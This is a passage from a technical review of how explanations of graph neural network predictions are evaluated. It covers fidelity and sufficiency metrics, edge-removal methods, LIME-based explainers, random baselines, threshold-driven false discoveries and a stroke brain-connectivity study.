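Papers average fidelity+ and fidelity− over many graphs. A good explanation has a high fidelity+ and a fidelity− close to 0. The definitions are worth checking in each paper, because *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses fidelity+ for the test that keeps only the explanation. Other papers check whether the predicted label changes, instead of measuring the change in output. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2023) defines sufficiency as the share of graphs that keep their label when only the explanation is left, and necessity as the share that change their label when the explanation is removed. High values are good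 for both.

The table gives the two fidelity scores for the ring classifier, which needs all six ring edges, and the either-or classifier, which needs edge 7 or edge 8.

| Classifier | Highlighted edges | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | All six ring edges | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | One ring edge and five irrelevant edges | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | All 36 edges | 1 | 0 |
| Either-or | Edge 7 | 0 | 0 |
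| Either-or | Edges 7 and 8 | 1 | 0 |

A list with five wrong edges out of six gets a perfect score on the removal test, because deleting any one ring edge breaks the ring. That list fails the sufficiency test, but the whole graph passes, so researchers compare explanations of similar size. Toyokuni and Yamada plot fidelity against sparsity, the share of nodes that the explanation leaves out. Chen and colleagues average fidelity over several sizes. They use "stability" in yet another sense, for the difference between the score at one size and this average.

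Combining the two tests into one number can be misleading when a graph contains redundant evidence. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is 0 if either is 0. Edge 7 alone fully justifies the either-or classifier's output, but its faithfulness is 0 because deleting it changes nothing. The paper proves that for some tasks the smallest subgraph that settles the class also has a faithfulness of 0. Such a subgraph gives one adequate reason for the prediction, but the harmonic mean favors explanations that list every reason. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. Reporting the two scores separately at least shows which test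 an explanation failed.

Wang and colleagues use a measure that needs no cut-off between highlighted and other edges. They alter the graph slightly at random, predict the change in output from the explanation, and average

(predicted change − actual change)²

This test suits LIME because LIME's coefficients predict such changes directly. Suppose the test deletes one random edge from the ring classifier's graph. With the coefficients for a keep probability of 0.5, LIME predicts a drop of 0.031 for a ring edge when the actual drop is 1, and the average squared error over all 36 edges is 0.156. With the coefficients for 0.9, the average squared error is 0.028. Both explanations rank the same six edges first, so the better score reflects only a closer match between LIME's samples and the test's. In general, the linear explanation with the lowest error is a least-squares fit to the test's own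 alterations, so any method that samples in the same way has an advantage.

### Two ways to remove an edge

A test can delete an edge from the graph, which in a GCN also strengthens the remaining messages, or it can keep the edge and set the messages along it to zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, proved that both methods give the same output in networks that add up neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN). In untrained networks on one small graph, the two methods' outputs differed by up to 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, which weights neighbours by learned attention.

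In their main experiment, which used GCNs and GATv2s, they ranked edges with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the edges go from absent to full strength. They built one ranking for deleting edges and one for silencing messages, then scored both rankings under both kinds of removal. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better than the other under the kind of removal it was built for. When they treated the two directions of an undirected edge as one unit, this held in all 11.

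A benchmark that deletes edges may therefore favour explainers that delete edges. The experiment did not include LIME, but the same mismatch could affect it, since StructuralGraphLIME removes components while the edge-weight version of LIME by Kasanishi and colleagues only weakens messages. The result can also depend on which model output is measured. Di Mauro and colleagues held GNNExplainer's rankings fixed for a GCN trained on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain a five-node house or a five-node ring. Silencing the messages changed the raw score more than deleting the edges did, but changed the probability less.

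### Scores on cut-down graphs

Like LIME, removal and sufficiency tests run the classifier on graphs unlike its training data, which can distort their scores. Suppose we test the earlier classifier g, which outputs 1 only if the ring is present and the graph is connected. Keeping only the six ring edges makes g output 0 if the software leaves the isolated nodes in place, and 1 if it drops them. Deleting any six branch edges disconnects the graph, so a list of six branch edges gets a perfect fidelity+ despite containing no ring edges.

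Trained networks show similar effects. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying) scored the known correct edges as an explanation, using a version of the sufficiency test in which 1 is best. The correct edges scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with known answers except one about benzene rings. Random edges scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and the exact reverse of the correct ranking scored highest on graphs made from handwritten digits. For toxic molecules, the network's internal vectors for the explanations resembled those of non-toxic molecules, so it classified toxic fragments as harmless.

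Their remedy is to let the network adapt to the reduced graphs. They remove the top fraction t of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs and compute

GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy on the reduced test graphs

A high value means the missing edges held information the network could not get elsewhere. A test of this used artificial graphs containing either houses or grids. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when the irrelevant edges were removed first. After fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges did not lower accuracy, while removing the correct edges lowered it once 10% of edges were gone.

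By this score, randomly chosen edges were more informative than those picked by Integrated Gradients, occlusion and three other methods. Amara and colleagues did not test LIME, but occlusion measures what LIME measures as the keep probability approaches 1. Random removal is a strong baseline when a prediction needs several edges at once, so the result counts less against these methods than it seems to. If 11 of the ring graph's 36 edges are removed at random, the ring breaks 91% of the time.

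Fine-tuning also changes the network being tested. Suppose a network recognises a benzene ring by its bonds, although the atom features would reveal the ring too. If the bonds are removed, the network can learn to use the atom features during fine-tuning. Accuracy then recovers, and the bonds score as uninformative even though the original network relied on them. The gaps can also reveal the class, for instance if an explainer removes rings from only one class and the network learns to recognise what remains. Kosan and colleagues train new networks on the explanations alone and on what is left after removing them, so the same problems could affect their results. These scores measure an explainer's performance across a whole dataset, so they can't show whether the explanation of one molecule is right.

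Di Mauro and colleagues mention two other repairs, robust fidelity and F-Fidelity. Robust fidelity deletes a random selection of the highlighted edges instead of all of them. For example, a test could delete each highlighted edge with probability 0.3. If the explanation lists the six ring edges, the graph loses 1.8 edges on average instead of six, yet the ring still breaks in 88% of draws. If it lists six irrelevant edges, the ring classifier's output never changes. The test can therefore still distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one, using graphs much closer to the original. However, the tester must choose the deletion probability, and a network may still be unreliable on graphs with only one or two edges missing. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model used for the evaluation, so its result also depends on how closely that model resembles the original.

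*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports removal scores but bases its main evaluation on human annotations. It argues that a poor score may only show that the network handles altered graphs poorly, and that the scores can favour explanations with redundant edges.

### Benzene rings and citation networks

Kasanishi and colleagues tested edge-weight LIME by comparing its explanations with known patterns and by removing edges. For the first test, they trained a network on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, to predict whether a molecule is aromatic. They treated the five or six bonds of the aromatic ring as the correct explanation and counted how many were among LIME's five or six highest-ranked edges. This is their only test that uses whole-graph labels.

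| Method | Benzene rings | BA-Shapes | Removal, Cora | Removal, Coauthor | Removal, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-weight LIME | 0.99 | 0.67 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Removing edges one at a time | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| Saliency maps | 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

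LIME found 99% of the ring bonds, compared with 90% for removing edges one at a time and 44% for GNNExplainer. Kasanishi and colleagues attribute this to LIME altering several edges at once, which lets it detect their joint effects. That is plausible, since the predicted probability of a ring may stay high with one bond missing and fall only when two or three are weak. But the result may not carry over to larger molecules. Random guessing finds 36% of the ring bonds, which suggests that the molecules had only about 17 bonds, so LIME had few coefficients to estimate. The paper gives a single average per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

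BA-Shapes is a node-classification task on one large random graph with 80 houses attached. LIME scored 0.67 on it, well below saliency maps at 0.91. Kasanishi and colleagues point out that the nodes have no features, so weakening the messages between them removes little information. However, three other methods found at least 80% of the house edges when applied to the same kind of network. The network therefore did respond to those edges, and the weakness lies in how LIME alters them or in its settings.

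In the removal test, the researchers deleted the five highest-ranked edges one after another. With yₖ for the output after k deletions, the score is the area

Σₖ ((y₀ − yₖ₋₁) + (y₀ − yₖ)) / 2, for k from 1 to 5

For the ring classifier, any list that starts with a ring edge gets the maximum of 4.5, whatever the other four edges are. A list with its first ring edge in fifth place gets 0.5. The area reflects how early the first decisive edge appears, and errors further down the list may not affect it.

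LIME and one-at-a-time removal nearly tied on Cora, at 2.13 and 2.14, and they were close on the other two networks. This is a good result for LIME, because one-at-a-time removal ranks edges by the drop each one causes when deleted alone, which is what the first step of the test measures. LIME was also faster, taking 1 second per explanation on Cora instead of 3.6, and 79 seconds on Amazon instead of 705. On molecules, LIME would normally be slower, because it commonly runs the classifier hundreds or thousands of times, while deleting each of 17 bonds in turn takes 17 runs.

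### Hubs, bridges and marked nodes

Toyokuni and Yamada tested StructuralGraphLIME mainly on planted patterns, using GINs that classified every test graph correctly. In one task, the network distinguished wheels from plain rings, so the correct explanation was the wheel's hub. In another, it distinguished two separate rings from two joined by a bridge. The table gives the results for the L1 penalty. SubgraphX searches for important connected subgraphs using Shapley values, and PGExplainer trains a second network to select edges.

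| Pattern | What counts as success | StructuralGraphLIME | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a wheel | Hub ranked first | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Hubs of two joined wheels | Both in the top two | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hubs of two joined wheels | At least one in the top two | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Bridge between two rings | Bridge in the top two | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
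| Marked nodes in a 4 × 4 grid | Share of the top four | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The group and fused penalties did about as well. On another task, which used series of three graphs, the three penalties scored between 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.61 for occlusion and 0.12 for random scores.

These tasks are unusually well suited to a method that deletes parts of the graph. Removing the hub turns a wheel into a ring, and removing the bridge leaves two separate rings, both kinds of graph that the network saw in training. Deleting a bond from a molecule rarely produces a graph like those in the training data. The pattern in the hub and bridge tasks is also only one or two components, so neither task includes a pattern like a six-edge ring whose edges matter only together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which score edges. Toyokuni and Yamada gave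 each node the highest score among its edges, so both ends of the top-scoring edge get the same score, and a hub can at best tie for first place.

StructuralGraphLIME did less well on the real molecules in the MUTAG dataset, where it beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer but lost to SubgraphX. The researchers set the features of the highlighted nodes to zero and measured how far the prediction score fell, with explanations limited to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the nodes. Zeroed features are unrealistic, so this comparison has the same weakness as other scores on altered graphs.

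### When the network uses something else

The table doesn't show that the training set for the two-hub task also included graphs that join one wheel to one plain ring. These had the same label as two joined wheels, so a single hub is enough for the label. SubgraphX placed at least one hub in its top two in 94% of cases. It scored 0 for finding both, but the network may have needed only one.

Faber and colleagues made the general version of this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). If the network predicts the label without using the planted pattern, a faithful explanation gets a low score. They designed three benchmarks to make such a mismatch less likely.

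In BA-2Motifs, the planted explanation can easily differ from the edges that drive the prediction. Each graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, and only the house has a triangle. A network could detect the triangle and output "ring" whenever there is none. For a graph with a ring, the planted explanation is the five ring edges, but deleting one would not create a triangle, so the prediction would not change. A LIME explanation that left out all five edges would therefore be correct.

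A low score is hard to interpret, since either the explainer or the assumed pattern could be wrong. A high score is better evidence. LIME could hardly have found 99% of the ring bonds in QM9 by chance, so the network probably did use them. However, an explainer might favour rings or dense regions in any graph, whatever the network does. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) cites work showing a similar problem with images, where some explanations of classifiers behave much like edge detectors, which trace outlines in a picture. To check for this, a user can explain a second network trained on shuffled labels. If the same bonds rank highest, the explainer is responding to the shape of the molecule.

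### Random edges as a baseline

The most detailed comparison of graph explainers with random choices is in *Probing GNN Explainers*, by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju. They tested seven explainers and two random baselines, one that selects node features and one that selects edges. Eight of their datasets were for node classification. For each node, they made perturbed copies by adding noise to about 10% of its features or rewiring a few of its edges. They then kept only the 25% of features or edges that the explanation ranked highest, and computed

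unfaithfulness = (1/|K|) Σ ‖f(u) − f(u after masking)‖

where K contains the node and its copies, the sum runs over every u in K, and f returns the class probabilities. The best possible score is 0. Instability is the share of the mask that changes between a node and a perturbed copy with the same prediction.

They also derived upper bounds on these scores. For GraphLIME, the bound is

unfaithfulness ≤ γ · (1 + |K|)/|K| · ‖(1 − r) ∘ x‖

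Here x is the node's feature vector, r has a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The last factor is the length of the part of x that the explanation discards. The constant γ depends on the network's weights. On a graph of bank customers in Germany, the measured scores never exceeded the bounds. However, a random selection that discards an equally long part of x has the same bound, so the bound is no evidence that GraphLIME selects features well.

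The measured scores are more informative.

| Graph | Unfaithfulness: GraphLIME | Random features | Random edges | Instability: GraphLIME | Random features | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.386 | 0.375 |
| Recidivism | 0.191 | 0.312 | 0.040 | 0.264 | 0.403 | 0.376 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.225 | 0.426 | 0.376 |
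| Cora | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.181 | 0.196 |
| PubMed | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.440 | 0.180 | 0.195 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.260 | 0.529 | 0.431 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.378 |

On the credit defaulter graph, random edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.020 and GraphLIME 0.038, where lower is better. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, GraphLIME did much better than random edges, at 0.260 against 0.431. But GraphLIME selects features, not edges. If a model hardly uses the edges, deleting a random three quarters of them changes the prediction little, so random edges score well. GraphLIME also beat random features, its proper baseline, on every graph. On Cora, that result means little, because discarding a random three quarters of a paper's own features changed the prediction by only 0.002.

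Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju write that random edges were the most faithful choice on most datasets. In their node classification results, however, random edges came first only on the recidivism graph. GraphLIME came first on all five academic graphs, and GraphMASK, a method that learns which messages a network can do without, came first on the two credit graphs. They also group GraphLIME with PGMExplainer as "surrogate-based" and report that the group is more stable on average than the others, but the two methods differ too much for a group average to be useful. On the credit defaulter graph, PGMExplainer was the least faithful of all the methods, with an unfaithfulness score of 0.283.

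The instability scores should also be compared with a random baseline. Two independent random selections of 25% disagree about an item with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is almost exactly the score of random edges on four of the graphs in the table. GraphLIME's explanations were the most faithful of all on ogbn-arxiv, but their instability was 0.374, so after a small change to the node they agreed with the originals only about as often as two random selections would. On PubMed, GraphLIME was more than twice as unstable as random features.

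The researchers also changed a sensitive feature, such as gender, in the three graphs with personal data and checked whether the explanation changed only when the prediction did. GraphLIME's mismatch scores were between 0.063 and 0.072, compared with around 0.4 for the random baselines.

For graph classification, they used a GCN with a mean readout on a set of 4,337 molecules. The comparison does not include GraphLIME.

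| Explanation | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.022 ± 0.029 | 0.366 ± 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.086 ± 0.046 | 0.473 ± 0.044 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.094 ± 0.052 | 0.490 ± 0.046 |
| Random node features | 0.105 ± 0.056 | 0.492 ± 0.046 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.154 ± 0.083 | 0.385 ± 0.118 |
| Plain gradients | 0.295 ± 0.078 | 0.363 ± 0.129 |

Random edges did better, though the standard errors are so large that many of the differences could be due to chance. The network's output barely changed when three quarters of the bonds were removed at random, so it may have relied mostly on which atoms were present. Nearly any list of bonds would pass a sufficiency test on such a network, and none would explain much. Anyone who wants LIME to rank edges should first delete random sets of edges and measure how much the output varies. If it hardly changes, a ranking of atoms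 or features is likely to be more useful. Otherwise, the explanation should clearly outperform random sets of the same number of edges.

Kosan and colleagues found that no method was best on all datasets, and that adding edges to an explanation sometimes made it less sufficient. Results across studies are mixed, according to He and Mishne, who note that saliency maps often beat more sophisticated methods. Neither of these larger comparisons ranks LIME on whole-graph labels, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the small tests on benzene rings, hubs and bridges.

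### Passing the tests without explaining anything

Some networks produce an explanation with each prediction. One part of the network selects a subgraph as the explanation, and another classifies it. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that these networks can classify perfectly while their explanations are unrelated to how they arrive at the label. Most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

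For example, the selecting part could work out from the whole molecule whether it is toxic, then pass on one harmless bond if it is and a different harmless bond if it is not. The classifying part needs only that bond to give the right label, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient, but it hides everything that led to the decision. Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can emerge in ordinary training, and that an attacker can plant them to conceal the use of sensitive attributes. They propose a new measure that reliably marks these explanations as unfaithful.

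LIME explains a classifier after training, so the classifier cannot develop this kind of code with it. LIME can still be applied to such a network by altering the whole input graph and ignoring the network's own explanation. In the imagined example, the edges that reveal toxicity would then affect the output, and LIME could detect them unless they affect it only in combinations that a linear surrogate misses.

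## How thresholds turn noise into findings

LIME almost never gives an edge a coefficient of exactly 0, even when the classifier ignores that edge, so users need a cut-off to get a short list. The cut-off can be a minimum coefficient or a fixed number of edges. The list doesn't show which edges scored highly because the classifier uses them and which did so by chance.

### False edges in the ring example

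With 1,000 samples and a keep probability of 0.5, each coefficient for the ring classifier has a standard error of 0.0075. The coefficients scatter around 0.031 for the six ring edges and around 0 for the thirty irrelevant ones. If the errors are roughly normal, the average number of irrelevant edges whose coefficient exceeds a cut-off c in absolute value is

30 × 2 × (1 − Φ(c / 0.0075))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

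| Cut-off | Ring edges above it | Irrelevant edges above it | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 15 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 48% |
| 0.015 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 19% |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 3.4 | 0.002 | under 0.1% |

At a cut-off of 0.01, the list contains the whole ring and five or six other edges, so almost half of the listed edges are irrelevant. At 0.02, only about one run in five lists an irrelevant edge, but some runs miss part of the ring. A user who doesn't know the standard error has no basis for choosing between the two cut-offs.

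The last column approximates the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported edges that are false. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) notes that LIME does not control such error rates. The paper tests two methods that do, and they nearly always kept the false discovery rate below the target of 0.2. For the comparison with LIME, the researchers set LIME's cut-off as if they knew its exact false discovery rate, which a user never knows.

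A cut-off that works for one sample size or classifier can fail for another. With 5,000 samples, fewer than 0.1 irrelevant edges exceed 0.01 on average, down from 5.5. In an earlier example, averaging the ring classifier with a function of edges 7 and 8 that a linear surrogate can't express raised the standard error to 0.016 and halved the ring coefficients to 0.016. At the cut-off of 0.02, which worked well before, the list now contains about six of the 28 edges that the classifier ignores and only two or three ring edges. Those ring edges have an average coefficient of about 0.031, twice the true value, because only edges whose error makes the estimate large enough exceed the cut-off.

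A top-ten list for the ring classifier always contains at least four irrelevant edges, because only six edges matter. Drawing more samples shrinks the coefficients of the irrelevant edges but doesn't take those edges off the list. With 1,000 samples, the largest irrelevant coefficient is typically about 0.017, more than half that of a true ring edge. In more than half of all pairs of runs, the two lists have no irrelevant edges in common.

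A sufficiency test can reveal a cut-off that is too high. At 0.03, the remaining subgraph usually lacks a ring edge and the prediction changes, which *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) calls a label flip. The test can't reveal one that is too low, because the extra edges leave the prediction unchanged.

False features also appear in explanations of trained models. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) applied LIME to a gradient boosting model trained on simulated data. For one input with a high predicted value, LIME attributed the largest contribution to a feature that was pure noise. The paper suggests that LIME may have made an error or that the model may have learned to use the noise. In the second case, LIME would have described the model correctly, but the feature would still be a false finding about the data.

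### A study of stroke patients

Neuroscientists usually want an explanation to show which connections set patients apart, not only why a classifier made one prediction, so they read it as a result about the disorder. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (Abrate and Bonchi, 2021) says that a brain-network classifier's predictions are of limited interest to neuroscientists because they have plenty of other tools for diagnosis.

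Ciezobka and colleagues studied 104 stroke patients, scanned within two weeks of the stroke, and 26 healthy controls. They divided each brain into 100 regions and estimated how strongly each region's activity drives that of every other region. For each possible connection, they trained 20 small random networks and compared the results with 100 shuffled versions of the target signal. This produced one directed graph per person. They standardised each connection using the control group's mean and standard deviation.

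They trained two classifiers on these graphs, a graph convolutional network and a random forest. They applied LIME to the forest, which was faster and slightly more accurate. The forest's inputs are 13 measures of local network structure, such as the number of connections into and out of a region. LIME presumably altered the connections and recalculated these measures for each altered graph, since it returned one coefficient per connection.

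The forest reached an AUC of 0.69, meaning it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher stroke score than a randomly chosen control 69% of the time. A classifier that guesses would score 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.064 for groups of this size, so the forest probably learned a real difference, though it still misranks nearly a third of such pairs. The published version, *End-to-End Stroke Imaging Analysis Using Effective Connectivity and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* (Ciezobka, Falco-Roget and colleagues, 2025), reports AUCs of 0.69 for the graph network, 0.72 for the random forest and 0.71 for a support vector machine.

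The researchers scored each region by adding up the LIME coefficients of all connections that start in it, separately for patients and controls. Positive values count towards stroke. They kept regions with scores above 0.02 for patients and below −0.02 for controls, a threshold they call "arbitrary". The preprint doesn't include the number of samples LIME used.

Ciezobka and colleagues mapped the remaining regions onto the brain surface. The regions that contributed most belonged to the visual, dorsal attention and ventral attention networks in patients, and to the ventral attention and frontoparietal networks in controls. In a caption in their preprint, the researchers call the dorsal attention network "distinctively necessary" for detecting a lesion. LIME coefficients can't establish necessity, because when a classifier needs only one of two edges, both get large coefficients at p = 0.5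 even though neither is necessary. The researchers themselves write that larger datasets should confirm their claims about the networks.

### What chance alone could produce

The coefficients of a region's 99 outgoing connections sum to the 0.02 threshold if they average 0.0002. Suppose the classifier uses none of the connections and each coefficient is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. The sum for a region then has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √99 ≈ 0.020 and exceeds 0.02 with a probability of 16%. In a single explanation, about 16 of the 100 regions would pass the threshold by chance, and about 16 more would fall below −0.02.

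The figure of 0.002 is invented, and the real noise in the study may be much smaller or larger. The result also depends on how the researchers combine values across patients. The "total" values in the preprint could be sums or averages for each group.

| Value for a region | Standard deviation of the error | Regions above 0.02 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 0.020 | 16 |
| Average over 104 patients, independent errors | 0.002 | 0 |
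| Sum over 104 patients, independent errors | 0.20 | 46 |
| Average over 104 patients, plus a shared error of 0.015 | 0.015 | 9 |

Averaging over patients removes nearly all independent noise, so if the study averaged its explanations, LIME's random sampling is an unlikely source of false regions. The source in the last row is harder to rule out. The classifiers were all trained on the same small group of people, and if one has learned an accidental pattern from that group, the pattern appears in every patient's explanation and averaging doesn't remove it.

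Such patterns easily arise by chance. For a connection unrelated to stroke, the difference between the averages of 104 patients and 26 controls has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. Among 9,900 independent connections of this kind, the largest difference would typically be about 0.87 standard deviations. A classifier trained directly on the connections might well rely on that one, and LIME would then correctly show this for patient after patient.

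Cross-validation gives little protection against mistaking noise for a finding. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their people, so the ten classifiers tend to learn the same chance patterns. Even LIME's sampling noise can be partly shared across patients if the software restarts from the same random seed for each one.

Another brain study, *Assessing atypical brain functional connectivity development*, averaged LIME values over people and then over each region's connections. The average over 99 connections is 1/99 of their sum. With the same noise of 0.002 per coefficient, a region's average would have a standard deviation of 0.0002, and a cut-off of 0.02 would be 100 times that. A threshold copied from one of these studies would therefore make no sense in the other.

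### Correct predictions, yes-or-no maps and earlier literature

Ciezobka and colleagues left out edges associated with wrong decisions because they saw no neurological meaning in them. If this means they left out misclassified people, the selection can make an uninformative connection look like a marker of stroke. For example, a classifier might predict stroke whenever one particular connection is strong, even though that connection is strong in half the patients and half the controls. Its predictions would be no better than chance. But the connection would always be strong and count towards stroke in the correctly classified patients, and always be weak and count against stroke in the correctly classified controls, so maps of these two groups would show a perfect marker. If the misclassified people were included, the effect would average out to zero in both groups.

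The phrase could also mean that they left out regions whose values had the wrong sign, below zero for patients or above zero for controls. Those values help estimate the noise, because noise is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of regions below −0.02 in the patients' map therefore suggests how many of those above 0.02 are there by chance. If 20 regions were above 0.02, finding only 2 below −0.02 would suggest that few of the 20 were noise, while finding 18 would suggest that most were. This estimate may be too high, since some connections may really count against stroke.

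The preprint describes summing all of a region's coefficients and then applying the threshold. Discarding the negative coefficients before summing would prevent the noise from cancelling out. In the example with noise of 0.002, the positive coefficients of a region would add up to about 0.08, and practically all 100 regions would pass.

The maps in the study show only whether a region passed the threshold, so a region at 0.021 looks the same as one at 0.2, while one at 0.019 is missing. A single map with 16 clearly marked regions also hides how unstable the selection is. If 16 regions pass by chance in each of two runs, the two maps have only two or three regions in common on average.

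Readers then tend to judge the map by whether it fits what they know. Ciezobka and colleagues note that earlier studies often found altered attention networks after stroke. They also suggest that the controls' maps resemble the vision and language networks, and that the classifier may have used language connections because stroke often impairs speech. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the maps, and stroke affects so many functions that most maps would have suggested some explanation. If 16 of 100 regions are highlighted at random, any given network of 14 regions has a 93% chance of containing at least one of them.

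This way of checking explanations is common. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies, of which 26 did not validate their explanations and 31 validated them only qualitatively, many by comparing the highlighted regions with earlier reports. In *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, 41 of 58 imaging studies relied on previous research to assess whether the model used regions specific to the disease. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) point out in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that there is no agreed alternative.

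Agreement with the literature is stronger evidence if a wrong map would probably have disagreed. Researchers can write down which regions they expect before they run LIME. They can also have experts judge the maps blind, which *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* recommends along with stability and deletion tests. For example, a neurologist could try to pick the real map from a set that also contains 19 random ones. A guess would succeed 5% of the time. Success would show only that the map looks like stroke, and the same review warns that an explanation can highlight plausible anatomy while the classifier relies on scanner artefacts elsewhere.

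### Which check detects which noise

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals from reruns | Noise from LIME's random samples | Bias common to all runs; accidental patterns in the classifier |
| Correction for many comparisons | False edges that pass because there are so many candidates | Any error that the intervals leave out |
| Ranking tests | Sampling noise that could change the list or its order | The same as intervals from reruns |
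| Classifiers trained on shuffled labels | Accidental patterns from a small dataset, along with sampling noise | Real group differences unrelated to the disease, such as age |
| New participants | Patterns specific to the first group of people | Group differences present in both datasets |

Rerunning LIME is the easiest check for noise. With ten runs, a 95% interval for a coefficient is its average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors. For a regional value, summing the coefficients within each run and then calculating the interval from those sums accounts for any correlation between the coefficients. Patel's seed-noise floor serves the same purpose when a study compares two conditions.

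A user can also make a rough check for noise from a single run by shuffling the recorded outputs among the perturbed graphs and refitting the surrogate many times. This takes no further runs of the classifier and shows how large the coefficients get when no edge matters. For the ring classifier with 1,000 samples, the refitted coefficients would have a standard deviation of 0.0078, close to the true standard error. Like reruns, this procedure detects only LIME's sampling noise.

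### Many edges at once

An interval for a single edge is too lenient when there are many edges. In the ring example, a 95% interval excludes 0 if the coefficient exceeds 0.015 in absolute value. On average, 1.5 of the thirty irrelevant edges exceed this threshold in each run, and 79% of runs contain at least one. For 9,900 irrelevant connections in a brain, the same rule would wrongly identify about 495 as relevant.

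*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found "active" brain regions because the scanner had measured thousands of points, and some passed an uncorrected threshold by chance. The paper reports that several methods for explaining AI models likewise produce plausible results for networks with random, untrained parameters. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

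The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false edge among 36 below 5%, each edge must differ from 0 at a significance level of 0.05/36, or 0.0014. This requires a coefficient of at least 3.2 standard errors, or 0.024, which five of the six ring edges reach on average. If the error of each edge is estimated separately from only ten reruns, the threshold rises to roughly 4.5 standard errors.

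The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, since it limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of the m edges from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and reports the first k edges. With q = 0.1, the cut-off in the ring example would typically be about 0.018, and the list would contain on average 5.8 ring edges and 0.5 irrelevant ones. The procedure suits a user who wants candidates for further experiments and can tolerate a few false ones.

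Both corrections require accurate standard errors. If a narrow kernel leaves few effective samples, or a penalty has shrunk the coefficients, the p-values are wrong and neither correction can fix them.

### Testing the ranking

A user who reports the top five edges is claiming that those edges belong in the top five, or that they are in the right order. An interval around each coefficient does not directly test either claim. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed tests for such claims in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. The tests assume that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, with known variances. Scores from a single LIME regression are not fully independent, but neither are those from KernelSHAP, which also come from a single regression, and the tests were still valid and somewhat conservative in the paper's KernelSHAP experiments.

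The highest score is partly high by luck, since it would not have come first otherwise. The test therefore asks how surprising its lead would be given that it came first. Let x₁ be the highest score and x₂ the runner-up, both with standard error σ. If the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the p-value is

p = 2 × (1 − Φ((x₁ − x₂) / (σ√2)))

If two edges score 0.040 and 0.030, each with σ = 0.0075, the difference between them has p = 0.35, so the user can't claim that the first edge's true score is higher.

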